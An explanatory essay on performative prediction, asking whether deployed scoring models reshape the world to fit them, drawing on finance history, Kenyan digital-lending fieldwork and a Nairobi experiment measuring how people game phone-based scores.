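# Whether deployed AI systems change the world to fit their models, and how to detect it

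## What it means for the world to be changed to fit a model

A predictive model is a set of rules, which a computer usually works out from past records, for guessing something not yet known, such as whether a borrower will repay, which video a viewer will watch, or what word comes next in a sentence. When people act on the guesses, they can change the outcomes the model predicts. Researchers call this influence performativity. It often makes a model less accurate, but sometimes it makes the world resemble the model more closely, and the model's accuracy rises even though the model itself hasn't changed.

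In a hypothetical example, a lender starts using a model's score for each applicant to decide who gets a loan and at what price. In the first months, the score is wrong about 20 of every 100 borrowers. Two years later, it is wrong about 12. Why did the error rate fall?

The model may have improved. Developers fit a model to training data, which here means records of past borrowers and whether they repaid. Two more years of lending gave them more records. If the new version picks up a pattern that was there all along, such as market traders paying late in the rainy season but still paying, the error rate falls even though no borrower has done anything differently.

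Alternatively, the borrowers may have changed. Once a model is deployed, meaning that its outputs affect real decisions, borrowers have a reason to care how it works. Suppose the model treats regular monthly payments as a sign of reliability. It used to misclassify people who paid in irregular lump sums but always cleared their debts. Some of them hear about the score and switch to monthly payments, so the model now classifies them correctly.

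Or perhaps only the records changed. The lender may roll overdue loans into new ones and record the old ones as repaid. Or it may stop lending to people with low scores and so never find out which of them would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on predictions that affect their own outcomes, describes the resulting feedback loop, in which later training data can contain only the loans that the lender approved. Wrongful refusals are then missing from the error rate, because nobody can identify them.

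All of this can happen at once, and the lender cannot tell from the error rate alone which of these happened. If the model learned something general about repayment, the lender can probably use it in a new town and keep much of the gain, but not if the gain came from borrowers in the old town adjusting their habits.

The same ambiguity arises for general-purpose AI, meaning models that people can use for many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. They are trained largely on text, and developers can measure their fit by how well they predict the next piece of it. If people begin to write like chatbots, new text becomes easier to predict even if nobody improves the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call the two routes to accuracy "learning" and "steering".

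### Three conditions for conformity

Conformity to the model is a change in the world, caused by a model's deployment, that makes the world match the model's assumptions better. Anyone who claims to have found it has to show three things:

1. Something changed: people's behaviour, the records about them, or the way an institution works.
2. Deployment caused the change.
3. The change raised the model's fit.

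An investigator should specify what changed, because altered records in the lending case satisfy the definition but are not evidence that any borrower behaves differently. To show that deployment caused the change, the investigator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the model. To judge fit, the investigator has to check the same version of the model against both situations, because otherwise an improvement in the model could be mistaken for a change in the world.

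Fit also depends on how it is measured. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) describes a much-used example in which a bank charges more to customers whom its model marks as risky. The higher rate makes them more likely to default, so the model ends up underestimating their risk. Fybish and Susnjak present the same mechanism as a classic self-fulfilling prophecy. Both descriptions can be correct. Suppose the model gives one group a 30% chance of default and an equally large group a 10% chance, and both figures are right at ordinary interest rates. The bank then charges the riskier group more, and 40% of them default. The 30% estimate is now too low, but the model ranks customers better than before. The chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen repayer, counting ties as half, rises from about 66% to 70%.

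Gaming is something else. It means changing what a model observes in order to get a better result, without changing the thing its developers want to measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family who discover that the number of books at home helps a model predict a student's success, and who go out and buy books. If the books stay on the shelf, the student's prospects are what they were and the prediction is now too rosy. (If the student reads them, the family has arguably stopped gaming.)

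Counter-performativity is a change caused by deployment that makes the world match the model less well. Gaming often causes it, but it can also happen when no one is trying to game the model. In an example from Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, drivers switch to it, and the road fills up.

Finally, ordinary drift is change that would have happened without the model. Fybish and Susnjak give the example of an ageing population, which changes a hospital's mix of patients regardless of the software it uses. Researchers usually treat drift as a problem that reduces a model's accuracy, but it could just as well increase it. If an economic boom lets nearly everyone repay their loans, a credit model that predicts high repayment rates will look very accurate, even though its deployment did nothing to cause the repayments.

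### Where the idea comes from

The closest earlier idea to conformity comes from the sociology of finance. *An Engine, Not a Camera* (MacKenzie, 2006) argues that financial economists altered the markets they set out to analyse. MacKenzie distinguishes the mere use of an economic model from use that changes markets. He calls the effect "Barnesian performativity", after the sociologist Barry Barnes, when it makes markets more like the model, and "counterperformativity" when it makes them less like it.

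The main example in both directions is the Black–Scholes model, published in 1973, which gives a price for an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a set price on or before a set date. According to MacKenzie and Bamford (2018), in *Counterperformativity*, options on the new Chicago exchange traded 30 to 40% above the model's prices on opening day. Prices soon fell towards the model's. Fischer Black, one of the model's inventors, sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for spotting pairs of options on the same share whose prices implied different volatility (how much the share was expected to swing). In the model, volatility belongs to the share, so both options should imply the same figure. Traders bought the cheaper option and sold the more expensive one, which narrows the gap. Early statistical tests of the model checked for this agreement, and the model broadly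 passed.

Markets later moved away from the model. During the 1980s, large investors adopted "portfolio insurance", a hedging method derived from it that required them to sell more as prices fell. On 19 October 1987, futures on the S&P 500, contracts that track an index of large American companies, fell 29%. Under the model's assumptions, the probability of such a fall was 10<sup>−160</sup>. The pattern of implied volatilities that the model predicts disappeared after the crash and has not returned.

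MacKenzie and Bamford are cautious about how much of this the model caused. The exchange opened just as the model appeared, and competition among professional traders might have pulled prices down by itself. No one knows how much portfolio insurance deepened the crash. MacKenzie also denies that just any formula could have become true through use. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake that doubled the price, traders who used the formula would have lost money and abandoned it. The sociologist Michel Callon had made a stronger claim, that economic theory can be made true by construction, but Santos and Rodrigues (2009) concluded that the research up to then did not support it.

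Conformity is close to Barnesian performativity but covers models fitted to data rather than theories whose assumptions economists write down, such as Black–Scholes. The assumptions of a model fitted to loan records, for example, are whatever patterns its developers extracted from the data. The developers also keep refitting the model, so the model and the world may both be changing.

In the London Review of Books essay *Making Up People* (2006), the philosopher Ian Hacking described a "looping effect" in which experts classify people, the people change in response, and the experts then have to revise the classification. Around 1970, a few psychiatrists began to diagnose multiple personality. Patients at first showed the symptoms their doctors expected, typically two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and this larger number became part of the standard description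 of the disorder.

By the definition above, this story starts as conformity but becomes something else when patients change in ways the diagnosis doesn't describe and the diagnosis changes in response. Looping requires only that people and categories keep changing each other, not that they fit better afterwards. Hacking called classified people "moving targets", and Tsou (2025) critically examines the claim that looping makes such categories inherently unstable. This matters for conformity because no model of people could fit well for long if the categories never settled.

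Charles Goodhart emphasized how regularities break down when policymakers use them. In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had failed, and the failures looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls responding at a conference in Sydney with a half-joking law that a regularity economists find in past figures "will tend to collapse" once the authorities use it to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its best-known form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the original regularity may be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

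Under Goodhart's law, the relationship between a measure and what it stands for breaks down when people aim at the measure. Conformity instead strengthens the relationship between a model and the world, and it can happen without anyone aiming at a measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues make the same point about performativity in general, noting that drivers who crowd a recommended road are not trying to manipulate anything.

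Robert Lucas made a related argument with more theory behind it. The target of Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, was the practice of estimating from past data how households and firms behave, and then simulating a new government policy as though they would go on behaving that way. But people form their habits in light of the policies they expect. Consumption is the simplest case. Suppose households spend a fixed share *k* of the income they expect to last, and ignore temporary ups and downs. An economist who can see only total income will then measure a response of spending to income equal to

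*k* × *V*<sub>lasting</sub> / (*V*<sub>lasting</sub> + *V*<sub>temporary</sub>),

where each *V* is the variance of that part of income. With *k* at 0.9 and equal variances, the measured response is 0.45. Now let the government smooth out most of the temporary swings, so that their variance falls to a third of the other. The response rises to 0.675, although households still spend nine tenths of the income they expect to last. Anyone who simulated the policy with the old figure got it wrong.

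In Lucas's argument, a new rule disturbs an old pattern but does not make the economy resemble the economist's model. His point about forecasting still applies here, though. He granted that the big economic models forecast well in the short run, but held that this was no evidence of how they would do under an untried policy. Likewise, a credit score that predicts well under one lending policy may owe some of its success to that policy.

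### Two meanings of "alignment"

In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system to follow human aims and values. The sociologist of science Joan Fujimura used the word differently. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) summarises Fujimura's account, in which scientists can complete work on a problem only if they make three levels of activity fit together: the experiment, the laboratory, and the wider social world of funders, regulators and other interested groups. Alignment in this sense means coordinating people who want different things, and it is never quite finished.

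Mwesigwa and colleagues, who studied credit scoring in Nairobi, use Fujimura's sense of alignment. They describe a two-way process in which practitioners make models "safe for worlds" and also make worlds "safe for models", which is where conformity belongs. A system can be aligned in one sense without being aligned in the other. A bank, a regulator and a software firm may coordinate smoothly around a score that serves borrowers badly. A model that follows its owner's aims exactly may still unsettle everyone who has to work with it.

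### Why conformity is not bad in itself

People have long rearranged the world to fit a scheme, often with good results. MacKenzie, drawing on the historian William Cronon, recounts how nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into standard grades. Railways and grain elevators mixed the harvests of many farmers, and inspectors graded the mixture. "No. 1 white winter wheat", for example, had to be plump, well cleaned and free from other grains. Buyers could then agree on a price for wheat that nobody had yet harvested. Schools do something similar when they teach every child the same spelling. Hacking pointed to the systems that identify young schoolchildren with developmental problems and give them special help. These systems help the children even though their criteria partly shape what counts as autism.

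A rise or fall in accuracy is a poor guide to whether a change did any good. Fybish and Susnjak compare two hospital models. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted. Staff give those patients extra care and some of them stay well, so the predictions for those patients turn out wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors who trust it may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then confirms the prediction.

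## How Kenyan lenders fitted scores to borrowers and borrowers to scores

The claim that lenders in Nairobi made the world "safe for models" comes from nine months of fieldwork between February and November 2025. Daniel Mwesigwa, a Ugandan researcher who had covered the region's startups as a journalist, lived in the city and followed four small companies that build credit-scoring tools. The largest, which Mwesigwa and colleagues give the pseudonym Moonshot, had 10 to 20 staff, and the others had fewer than ten each. Mwesigwa sat in on work sessions, visited banks, went to 11 industry events and recorded 32 interviews with 30 people. Thirteen of them worked in AI and data, eight worked in financial services, and the rest were consultants, investors and policy staff. The sample had no category for borrowers, so most of what the study reports about them comes from people who lend to them or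 score them.

Modern Kenyan credit scoring grew out of mobile money. In 2007 Safaricom, the country's dominant phone company, launched M-Pesa, which lets people send each other money by phone. In 2012 Safaricom and a commercial bank added M-Shwari, which offers savings accounts and small, short loans without collateral. The two companies scored applicants partly on call records and airtime purchases. Two American startups, Tala and Branch, arrived in 2014 and 2015 with loan apps that gathered data from the borrower's own phone, because they had no access to Safaricom's records. Lenders could also consult three credit reference bureaus, companies that collect reports of who has repaid. The apps attracted a lot of attention but were a small part of the market. MicroSave's *Making Digital Credit Truly Responsible* (2019) attributes 97% of digital loans to banks, most of them working with phone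 companies.

### From a text message to a credit limit

M-Pesa users and many bank customers get a text message after every transaction. If a borrower installs a loan app and lets it read these messages, the lender can use them to rebuild a rough bank statement. One startup's chief executive told Mwesigwa that she would use email receipts the same way in the United States.

People have to interpret the messages before they are useful. A Moonshot employee described spending four hours reading transaction messages by hand to learn how people earned, spent, saved and bet. Another interviewee's team labelled 50,000 messages for a Silicon Valley company that wanted to enter Kenya. The client supplied a list of labels, such as "amount" and "utilities", and the team suggested adding "sports betting" and "food". Alternative data (records other than formal credit history) thus contained a good deal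 of local judgment before anyone fitted a model to it.

Next, data scientists turned the labelled messages into features, which are numbers a model can use, such as a borrower's income in the previous month or the month before that. They could produce hundreds but usually kept fewer than 20. One interviewee called it a "PR exercise" when companies boasted of thousands.

A data scientist at a large bank described a common way to turn features into a score. The bank cuts each feature into ranges, such as low, middling and high income, and uses past borrowers' records to find a weight for each range. It then adds up an applicant's weights. If the total is *s*, the estimated probability of default is

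1 / (1 + e<sup>−*s*</sup>),

so a total of 0 means a 50% chance of default and a total of −2 means about 12%.

The score then helps set a credit limit. At another bank, 85% of the final score came from the credit bureau and 15% from the bank's own model. The bank also checked what the customer could afford, and would lend 1,000 shillings (about $8) to someone who could afford 1,500.

Finally, the borrower repays or doesn't, and the result becomes training data. Lenders use "application" models for new customers and "behavioural" models for customers with a repayment record. One bank updated its behavioural models every month. Moonshot, which had at least 15 models, did so less regularly and relied more on its assumptions about borrowers' psychology. In both cases, the new data come from people whose loans depended on an earlier version of the model.

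### How the models adjusted to borrowers

A lender with a new product has no repayment records to learn from. Banks therefore began with "expert scorecards", in which experienced loan officers decided which characteristics mattered and how many points each was worth. A consultant who had worked on the earliest Kenyan models called this "guesswork, but expert guesswork".

Some guesses about who would repay were wrong. Moonshot's first model used little more than the total money that had passed through a person's accounts in six months and how much their spending varied. The team assumed that someone who handled 1.5 million shillings would certainly repay a loan of 500, but borrowers repaid only about one loan in five. The team concluded that people with a lot of cash didn't mind small penalties, and that many had five or six lenders and chose whom to pay first. Moonshot then used surveys and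 focus groups to understand borrowers better. This was ordinary learning, since the company changed its model to suit borrowers who had not changed.

Moonshot also stopped dividing applicants into those who would default and those who wouldn't, and instead gave doubtful applicants smaller loans. If two people could each afford 20,000 shillings but one had a worrying history, that person started with a lower limit and could work up to 20,000. Limits in the market started as low as $0.80.

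Small loans to doubtful applicants give the lender repayment data that it wouldn't get by refusing them. But repaying a dollar is weak evidence that someone would repay a hundred. A borrower who wants the larger loan also has a reason to repay the small one whatever their finances, so the loan limit influences the behaviour that the lender is trying to observe.

A data scientist at one bank said that customers had worked out that a busy account raised their loan limit, which left the system "subject to manipulation". Account activity had become a worse guide to repayment once customers could profit from inflating it. The bank responded by capping the effect, so that activity could raise a limit by only a certain percentage, because other features counted too. The cap presumably also holds down the limits of some honest traders, whose accounts are busy because business is good.

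### How borrowers came under pressure to fit the models

Rising limits give borrowers a reason to behave in ways the lender approves of. MicroSave interviewed Kenyan borrowers for a 2019 study and found that most had started with limits below $10. Most also knew how to raise them because lenders kept explaining it in their marketing. They borrowed regularly and repaid early, and some M-Shwari customers also saved more and made more M-Pesa transactions. Business owners had the most success, while limits for young people, casual labourers and the unemployed grew slowly or hardly at all.

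MicroSave's description of repeat saving and early repayment as gaming the system is too broad. A borrower who starts paying on time to get a higher limit has changed the behaviour the lender wants to predict. If the score becomes more accurate as a result, that is conformity. Passing the same money through an account several times is gaming. Borrowing from a cousin to repay early is harder to classify, because the lender gets its money but the borrower is no better off.

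In other cases the lender changed how it treated a habit, but it is unknown whether the habit changed. Moonshot gives each handset an identifier and checks whether several people have used it to borrow. An employee gave the example of a phone used for 20 loan applications in ten days, under four phone numbers. That may well be fraud, but people in rural Kenya and in poorer urban households often share phones, and these are the customers such companies say they want to include. Mwesigwa and colleagues argue that lenders have turned an ordinary practice into a sign of risk. They do not show that any family stopped sharing. If none did, some families get worse terms, but their behavior has not changed to fit the model.

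Blacklisting put more direct pressure on borrowers. By 2020 lenders had reported more than 2.6 million people to the credit bureaus for not repaying, and about 15% of them owed less than $2. According to MicroSave, clearing one's name cost about $22 in 2019, when about half of the digital borrowers with seriously overdue loans owed less than $10. *Fintech for the poor?* (Kim and Duvendack, 2025) describes a Nairobi man whose lender reported him for a debt of 400 shillings, less than $3, and who then couldn't get a loan from the other companies he tried. A 2021 law aimed to protect people with debts this small.

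Blacklisting can reduce defaults by frightening people into repaying, or by keeping defaulters from borrowing again. Only the first changes how people repay. Neither worked completely. About 19% of the borrowers with bad digital loans in 2018 already had at least one bad loan from the previous two years, so lenders had not shut them out. Some people who had settled their debts told MicroSave that the trouble and expense had put them off digital loans.

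Officials encouraged borrowers to think of their conduct as something lenders would judge. In 2025 Susan Auma Mang'eni, the senior civil servant responsible for small businesses, spoke in an online audio broadcast about the Hustler Fund, a state lending scheme that scores borrowers on data from banks and phone companies. "Your behavior is your property," she told listeners, and complained that Kenyans were "serial defaulters". Mwesigwa and colleagues interpret her remarks as a call to become "good" debtors. The broadcast is evidence of what an official wanted, but nobody measured whether the roughly 75 listeners repaid more afterwards.

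### How borrowers got round the scores

Many borrowers found ways to avoid the pressure. Kim and Duvendack interviewed 30 digital borrowers in Nairobi's informal settlements, found through referrals. Of these, 28 had used more than one digital lender and nine had used five or more. Thirteen had failed to repay a loan altogether. Kim and Duvendack report that borrowers who defaulted with one lender moved on to another, and that many switched off their phones to escape debt collectors' calls. A sample gathered through referrals can't show how common these tactics are, but a larger survey cited by MicroSave found that 35% of digital borrowers had used more than one digital lender and 14% had loans from several at the time.

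People borrowed from several lenders because first loans were often too small for what they needed, and repayment fell due so soon that some took a new loan to pay off the old one. Suppose a woman owes one lender 1,000 shillings on Friday and borrows 1,100 from another to pay it. The first lender records a punctual repayment and raises her limit, although her debts have grown. If many customers do this, the lender's next model will underestimate the risk of lending to people like her, and the error will show up only when the other lenders stop lending.

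To a lender, the same behaviour can look like crime. MicroSave found that 26.4% of borrowers with more than one digital loan had taken two within 30 days. It calls this "a definite indicator of identity fraud" when discussing lenders, but when discussing borrowers it explains multiple loans as a way to cope with low limits and irregular income. That explanation makes the fraud claim hard to accept, at least as a general rule.

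Mwesigwa and colleagues also cite earlier research on borrowers who change SIM cards. Many lenders identify people by phone number, so a new card can separate a borrower from an unpaid debt. Phone companies also resell numbers that have been out of use for a while, so a new owner can inherit a stranger's debts, and even a place on the blacklist. An engineering manager at one phone company described numbers that had belonged to six or seven people. Moonshot's handset identifier makes it harder to escape a debt by changing cards, but it also catches families who share a phone.

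### Did borrowers come to fit the scores?

Mwesigwa and colleagues base their claim that users "begin to reshape their actions and practices" on lenders' concerns about gaming. They did not compare borrowers' behaviour before and after scoring, or scored people with unscored people. (An experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya did test how people respond to being scored.) Their evidence is much stronger for what lenders did: which habits they counted as risky, how they set limits and how they explained failure.

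MicroSave's figures come closer to a before-and-after comparison. At banks that lent through phone companies, 26% of the digital loans made in 2016 and 27% of those made in 2017 went more than 90 days overdue. In 2018 the figure was 6%, although these banks more than doubled their number of loans. MicroSave suggests in one place that the lenders' algorithms had improved, and in another that customers had learned how digital loans worked and come to value them enough to repay. As with the hypothetical lender whose error rate fell, the published figures don't show whether the algorithms or the customers changed.

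A third explanation is that lenders keep the borrowers who were reliable from the start, which lowers the default rate even if neither models nor habits improve. A bank product manager told Mwesigwa that 20 to 30% of new borrowers in the mass market default, but that those who repay tend to keep repaying and become a "repeat base". Suppose a lender starts with 1,000 new customers and 25% default. It then lends to the 750 who repaid, of whom 5% default, and to 250 newcomers, of whom 25% default. Its overall default rate falls from 25% to 10%.

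Default rates remained high after 2018, whatever caused that year's improvement. Kim and Duvendack cite a 2021 survey, taken after the pandemic had reduced incomes, in which 50.9% of people with mobile bank loans and 46.3% of those with app loans had defaulted. For 2024, Mwanaspoti's *Heat on digital lenders as default rate hits up to 40pc* cites the lenders' own association as putting defaults on digital loans at up to 40%, against 16.4% for commercial bank loans.

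These numbers don't form a trend, because some count people and others count loans. In MicroSave's data, 16% of digital loans had gone bad, but 38% of digital borrowers had at least one bad loan. Still, the later figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that scoring had turned most borrowers into the reliable debtors lenders wanted. They don't prove that the models fitted badly, because a lender that expects 40% of its borrowers to default has made an accurate forecast if 40% do.

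### Why the Gini measure does not imply a default rate

The lenders in the study judged their models mainly by the Gini coefficient. (Economists use a measure of the same name for income inequality.) In credit scoring it is

Gini = 2 × AUC − 1,

where AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the ranking measure from the earlier bank example: the chance that a defaulter has a higher risk score than a repayer. A model that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5 and a Gini of 0. A model that ranks every defaulter as riskier than every repayer has a Gini of 1. One bank's data scientist considered 0.6 good for a behavioural model and 0.3 decent for an application model, which has less data to work with.

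The product manager who described the repeat base complained of seeing 15 to 30% of borrowers default despite scorecards with a Gini of 0.80 to 0.85. Mwesigwa and colleagues conclude that such a high Gini "should typically produce default rates of 3-6%", and that the true Gini was probably 0.25 at most. This doesn't follow, because the Gini depends on how well a model ranks defaulters against repayers, not on how many of each there are.

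A hypothetical model places 90% of future defaulters and 10% of future repayers in a high-risk group, and everyone else in a low-risk group. Its AUC is 0.90 and its Gini is 0.80. A lender uses it on 1,000 applicants in each of two towns. If all of them got loans, 50 would default in the first town and 300 in the second.

| | Town where 50 would default | Town where 300 would default |
|---|---|---|
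| Gini | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Default rate if the lender accepts everyone | 5% | 30% |
| Default rate if it accepts only the low-risk group | 0.6% | 4.5% |

The default rate depends on who applies and whom the lender accepts. A bank with an excellent model can still have a 30% default rate if it lends to nearly everyone in a risky market.

The Gini also doesn't measure whether the predicted probabilities are right. If a lender halves every estimate, the ranking and the Gini stay the same, but the lender now expects half as many defaults. The product manager's model may have ranked people well but underestimated everyone's risk, or it may have ranked people worse in use than in testing. To find out, the bank would have to recalculate the Gini on the new loans and compare predicted with actual defaults at each level of the score.

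A rising Gini isn't necessarily good news either. At the bank that charged its riskier customers more, the Gini would have risen because more of those customers defaulted. A test for conformity would need the Gini of an unchanged model at two dates, which Mwesigwa and colleagues do not report for any model. When Moonshot launched its new score, its technology chief said the score was 80% better than three rival scores at telling good borrowers from bad, but did not name the rivals.

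### What happened when the state dropped the blacklist

The Hustler Fund tried to lend without some of the usual checks. The government launched it on 30 November 2022 for people whom existing lenders excluded or offered as little as 100 shillings. New borrowers could get 500 shillings for 14 days, and had to keep borrowing to raise their limits. The engineering manager told Mwesigwa that the designers had left out two important features, sports betting and how much money passed through a customer's account. The president announced that the Fund would not report defaulters to the credit bureaus.

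Repayment rates were low. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's *Failing the Hustlers* (2025) puts the default rate at 68.3%. The Commission is an advocacy group that wants the government to scrap the Fund, but the engineering manager gave a similar figure, with repayment "well below 40%", compared with around 60% for mobile loans in general.

The date of the 68.3% figure is uncertain. The Kenya Human Rights Commission's report gives it alongside the total lent by December 2023, but *Numbers don't lie as Hustler Fund's viability questioned*, The Standard's article on the report, dates both to December 2022. If the earlier date is right, the Fund was at most a month old and its first loans had been due for about two weeks, so many of the "defaulters" might only have been late. The Auditor General could not give an opinion on the Fund's accounts because documents were missing.

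Even a reliable figure would not show why the Fund did badly. The model may have been at fault, because it ignored useful features and the Fund lent to people whom a lender with a better model would have turned down or lent less. Or the same people might have repaid if they had feared the blacklist. That would mean other lenders' scores work partly because borrowers fear punishment, which is what Mwesigwa and colleagues mean by making the world safe for models. The Fund dropped the features and the blacklist together, its customers were people other lenders had avoided, and people in the industry saw it more as a political promise than a business. Any of these could explain the defaults. If the Fund had scored everyone in the same way but warned a randomly chosen half that it would report them for not repaying, the difference in repayment between the two halves would have shown how much the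 threat mattered.

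## A Kenyan experiment on how people respond to being scored

A randomised experiment in Nairobi measured how far people will go to raise a score, which lenders' complaints about gaming don't show. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) describes an app that 1,557 adults installed on their own smartphones. Like a loan app, it ran in the background and recorded calls, texts, battery level, location and app use, more than 1,000 measures in all. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so they instead paid participants by mobile money at the end of each week.

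For the first 19 weeks, the app made offers at random. In some weeks it paid a flat sum whatever people did, and the researchers used these weeks to learn how each person normally used the phone. In other weeks it paid for one behaviour, for example 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. A few offers deducted money for each call or text.

Then, from November 2019 to January 2020, participants earned money based on how the app classified them. One offer promised up to 1,000 shillings to anyone classified as a high earner. Others rewarded people for using their phones like someone who was married or who scored well on an intelligence test. The researchers derived the high-earner rule from survey data on each person's income and phone use during the flat-payment weeks. It added 0.625 shillings for each call made and 0.065 for each text received, and subtracted 0.395 for each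 text sent. Some participants saw only the offer, while others also saw the rule and a calculator that showed what they would earn for different numbers of calls and texts.

### How far it pays to move

Björkegren and colleagues predict people's responses with a short formula. Suppose someone normally makes *x* calls a week, and a rule pays β for each call. If the person makes *x*<sup>∗</sup> calls instead, the gain is

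β(*x*<sup>∗</sup> − *x*) − ½*c*(*x*<sup>∗</sup> − *x*)<sup>2</sup>.

The first part is the extra money. The second is the trouble of changing, where *c* is larger for behaviours that are harder to change. Because of the square, each further call is more trouble than the one before. The next call earns β and adds *c*(*x*<sup>∗</sup> − *x*) of trouble, so a person gains by adding calls until the two are equal, at *x*<sup>∗</sup> = *x* + β/*c*.

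For several behaviours at once, the formula becomes

*x*<sup>∗</sup> = *x* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>β,

where *x*, *x*<sup>∗</sup> and β are now lists with one entry per behaviour, and *C* is a table of costs. (β here means the rule's weights. In the theory of retraining, the same letter can stand for feedback strength, which is how far an outcome moves when a prediction does.) If changing one behaviour doesn't make another easier or harder to change, the formula just divides each weight by its own cost. People therefore move furthest on behaviours that are well rewarded and cheap to change.

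The researchers estimated *c* at 0.035 for texts sent and 0.48 for calls made. If a rule paid 0.7 shillings per text and 2.4 per call, a typical participant would send 0.7/0.035 = 20 more texts and make 2.4/0.48 = 5 more calls. Texts would increase more even though the rule pays more than three times as much for a call. The extra texts would earn 14 shillings and the extra calls 12, but the effort of changing behavior would offset half of that 26-shilling gain.

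Gaming harms the predictions because people differ in how easily they can change their behaviour. If everyone responded like this, the researchers could subtract 26 from every total. But participants at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th. Someone twice as able as the typical participant would add 40 texts and 10 calls and earn an extra 52 shillings. Their total would then be 26 shillings higher than that of a typical participant with the same income and normal habits, and no fixed correction could remove the difference. The researchers also couldn't easily identify the more able participants, since people who reported advanced technical skills found changes only 9% easier on average.

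The formula assumes a linear rule, which multiplies each behaviour by a weight and adds up the results. The rules in the experiment also used at most three behaviours, so that people could read them on small screens. If a bank scorecard divides income or account activity into ranges, the score changes only when a borrower moves from one range to another, so the borrower has reason to move just past the edge of a range or not at all.

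### Which behaviours moved

The cost estimates imply the following changes for a typical participant:

| Behaviour | Extra per week for each shilling of reward |
|---|---|
| Texts sent | 29 |
| Texts received | 27 |
| Calls made | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 0.2 |

People changed their texting much more than their calling. Björkegren and colleagues also report that people changed outgoing communication more easily than incoming. The difference is clear for calls, but the two figures for texts are almost the same, perhaps because friends will send a text if asked. Simple counts changed more than complicated measures, such as how much the number of texts varies from day to day. That comparison is rougher because one more text and one more unit of variation are not equivalent changes.

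The individual estimates are uncertain. When the researchers compared weeks directly, without the cost model, each shilling per text raised the number of texts sent by about 25 a week, with a standard error of 16. None of the five direct effects they report in full is clearly different from zero by itself. But a joint test makes it very unlikely that people weren't responding at all (*p* < 0.001).

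Some payments had side effects. Rewarding people for missed incoming calls also led them to send more texts, possibly to ask someone to ring. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes a survey in which outsiders guessed how Kenyans would respond to such offers. One respondent planned to call a friend and leave both phones connected all day. The guesses were a weak substitute for measurement, since the costs they implied had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs from the experiment.

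People also had to know the rule to respond to it as intended. Participants who saw only the high-earner offer sent more texts and made fewer calls on average, which was the opposite of what the rule rewarded, but these changes could be due to chance. Those who saw the rule made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts, again with wide uncertainty. Across all the rules, 38.5% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the rule was secret, and 75.4% did when the researchers disclosed it. Kenyan lenders who advertised how to raise a loan limit were therefore giving borrowers information they would not have had under a secret score.

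### What it cost to reveal the rule

The researchers measured a rule's error as the typical gap between what someone was paid under the rule and what they should have been paid given their true characteristic. Across all the characteristics tested, rules fitted in the standard way had an error of $3.78 when they were kept secret and $4.64 when they were disclosed, an increase of 23%.

They also tested rules designed to allow for gaming. A standard method looks for the weights that best predict income from normal behaviour. The alternative looks for the weights that best predict income from the behaviour those same weights would produce, which means minimising the average of

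(*y* − α − β(*x* + *C*<sup>−1</sup>β))<sup>2</sup>,

where *y* is the payment a person should get and α is a fixed sum. In the income rule, this left the reward for calls nearly unchanged but cut the penalty for each text sent from 0.395 to 0.107. It also dropped texts received and added a penalty for evening texts, which are slightly harder to change. Such rules are a little less accurate on undisturbed data because they give up some information that would have been useful if nobody had responded.

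When disclosed, the redesigned rules had an error of $4.13, which is 9.3% more than the standard rules had when secret and 11% more than the redesigned rules had when secret. Removing every easily changed behaviour would be simpler, but in simulations it removed useful information and sometimes made predictions worse.

The estimated loss from disclosure has changed between versions of the paper, which was first written in 2018. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) put it at 23% for standard rules and about 8% for redesigned ones. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023), by the same researchers, put it at 17% and 6%. The standard errors in the 2025 version are 5.9 and 4.2 percentage points, so differences of this size are not surprising.

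There are stronger reasons not to treat 23% as a general loss from transparency. The researchers chose characteristics partly because the standard and redesigned rules for them were different enough to compare. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that this tends to select rules that are unusually sensitive to gaming. The criterion was not in their original plan, which is dated August 2019 in a public register of economics trials (AEA RCT Registry, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, 2019).

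The appendix also contains a check that complicates the finding on disclosure. It leaves out participants whom the app had earlier paid to change a behaviour used in the rule. Among the rest, disclosing the standard rules seemed to reduce their error, from $5.12 to $4.68, although the first figure is imprecise. The redesigned rules still did better than the standard ones, whether secret or disclosed. The evidence that allowing for gaming helps is therefore stronger than the evidence about how much disclosure worsens the rules' performance.

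Phone use was also a poor predictor of income and intelligence scores, explaining only about 3% of the variation in each. Even if nobody gamed it, a rule for predicting either one was little better than paying everyone the same.

### Why refitting may not solve the problem

Companies commonly deal with gaming by keeping a rule secret and refitting it on new data. Björkegren and colleagues use a simulation to show how refitting can fail even when nothing else changes. Each simulated person has an outcome and three behaviours. The behaviour that best predicts the outcome is also the easiest to change. A random half of the people find every change ten times easier than the other half.

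An ordinary regression gives this behaviour a weight of 3.01 and the other two 0.1 each. Its average squared error on undisturbed data is 0.25. When people respond, the less able half raise the behaviour by about 3, which raises their predictions by about 9, while the more able half raise it by about 30, which raises their predictions by about 90. Outcomes typically differ from the average by only about 3, so the average squared error rises to 4,198. Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of about 10.

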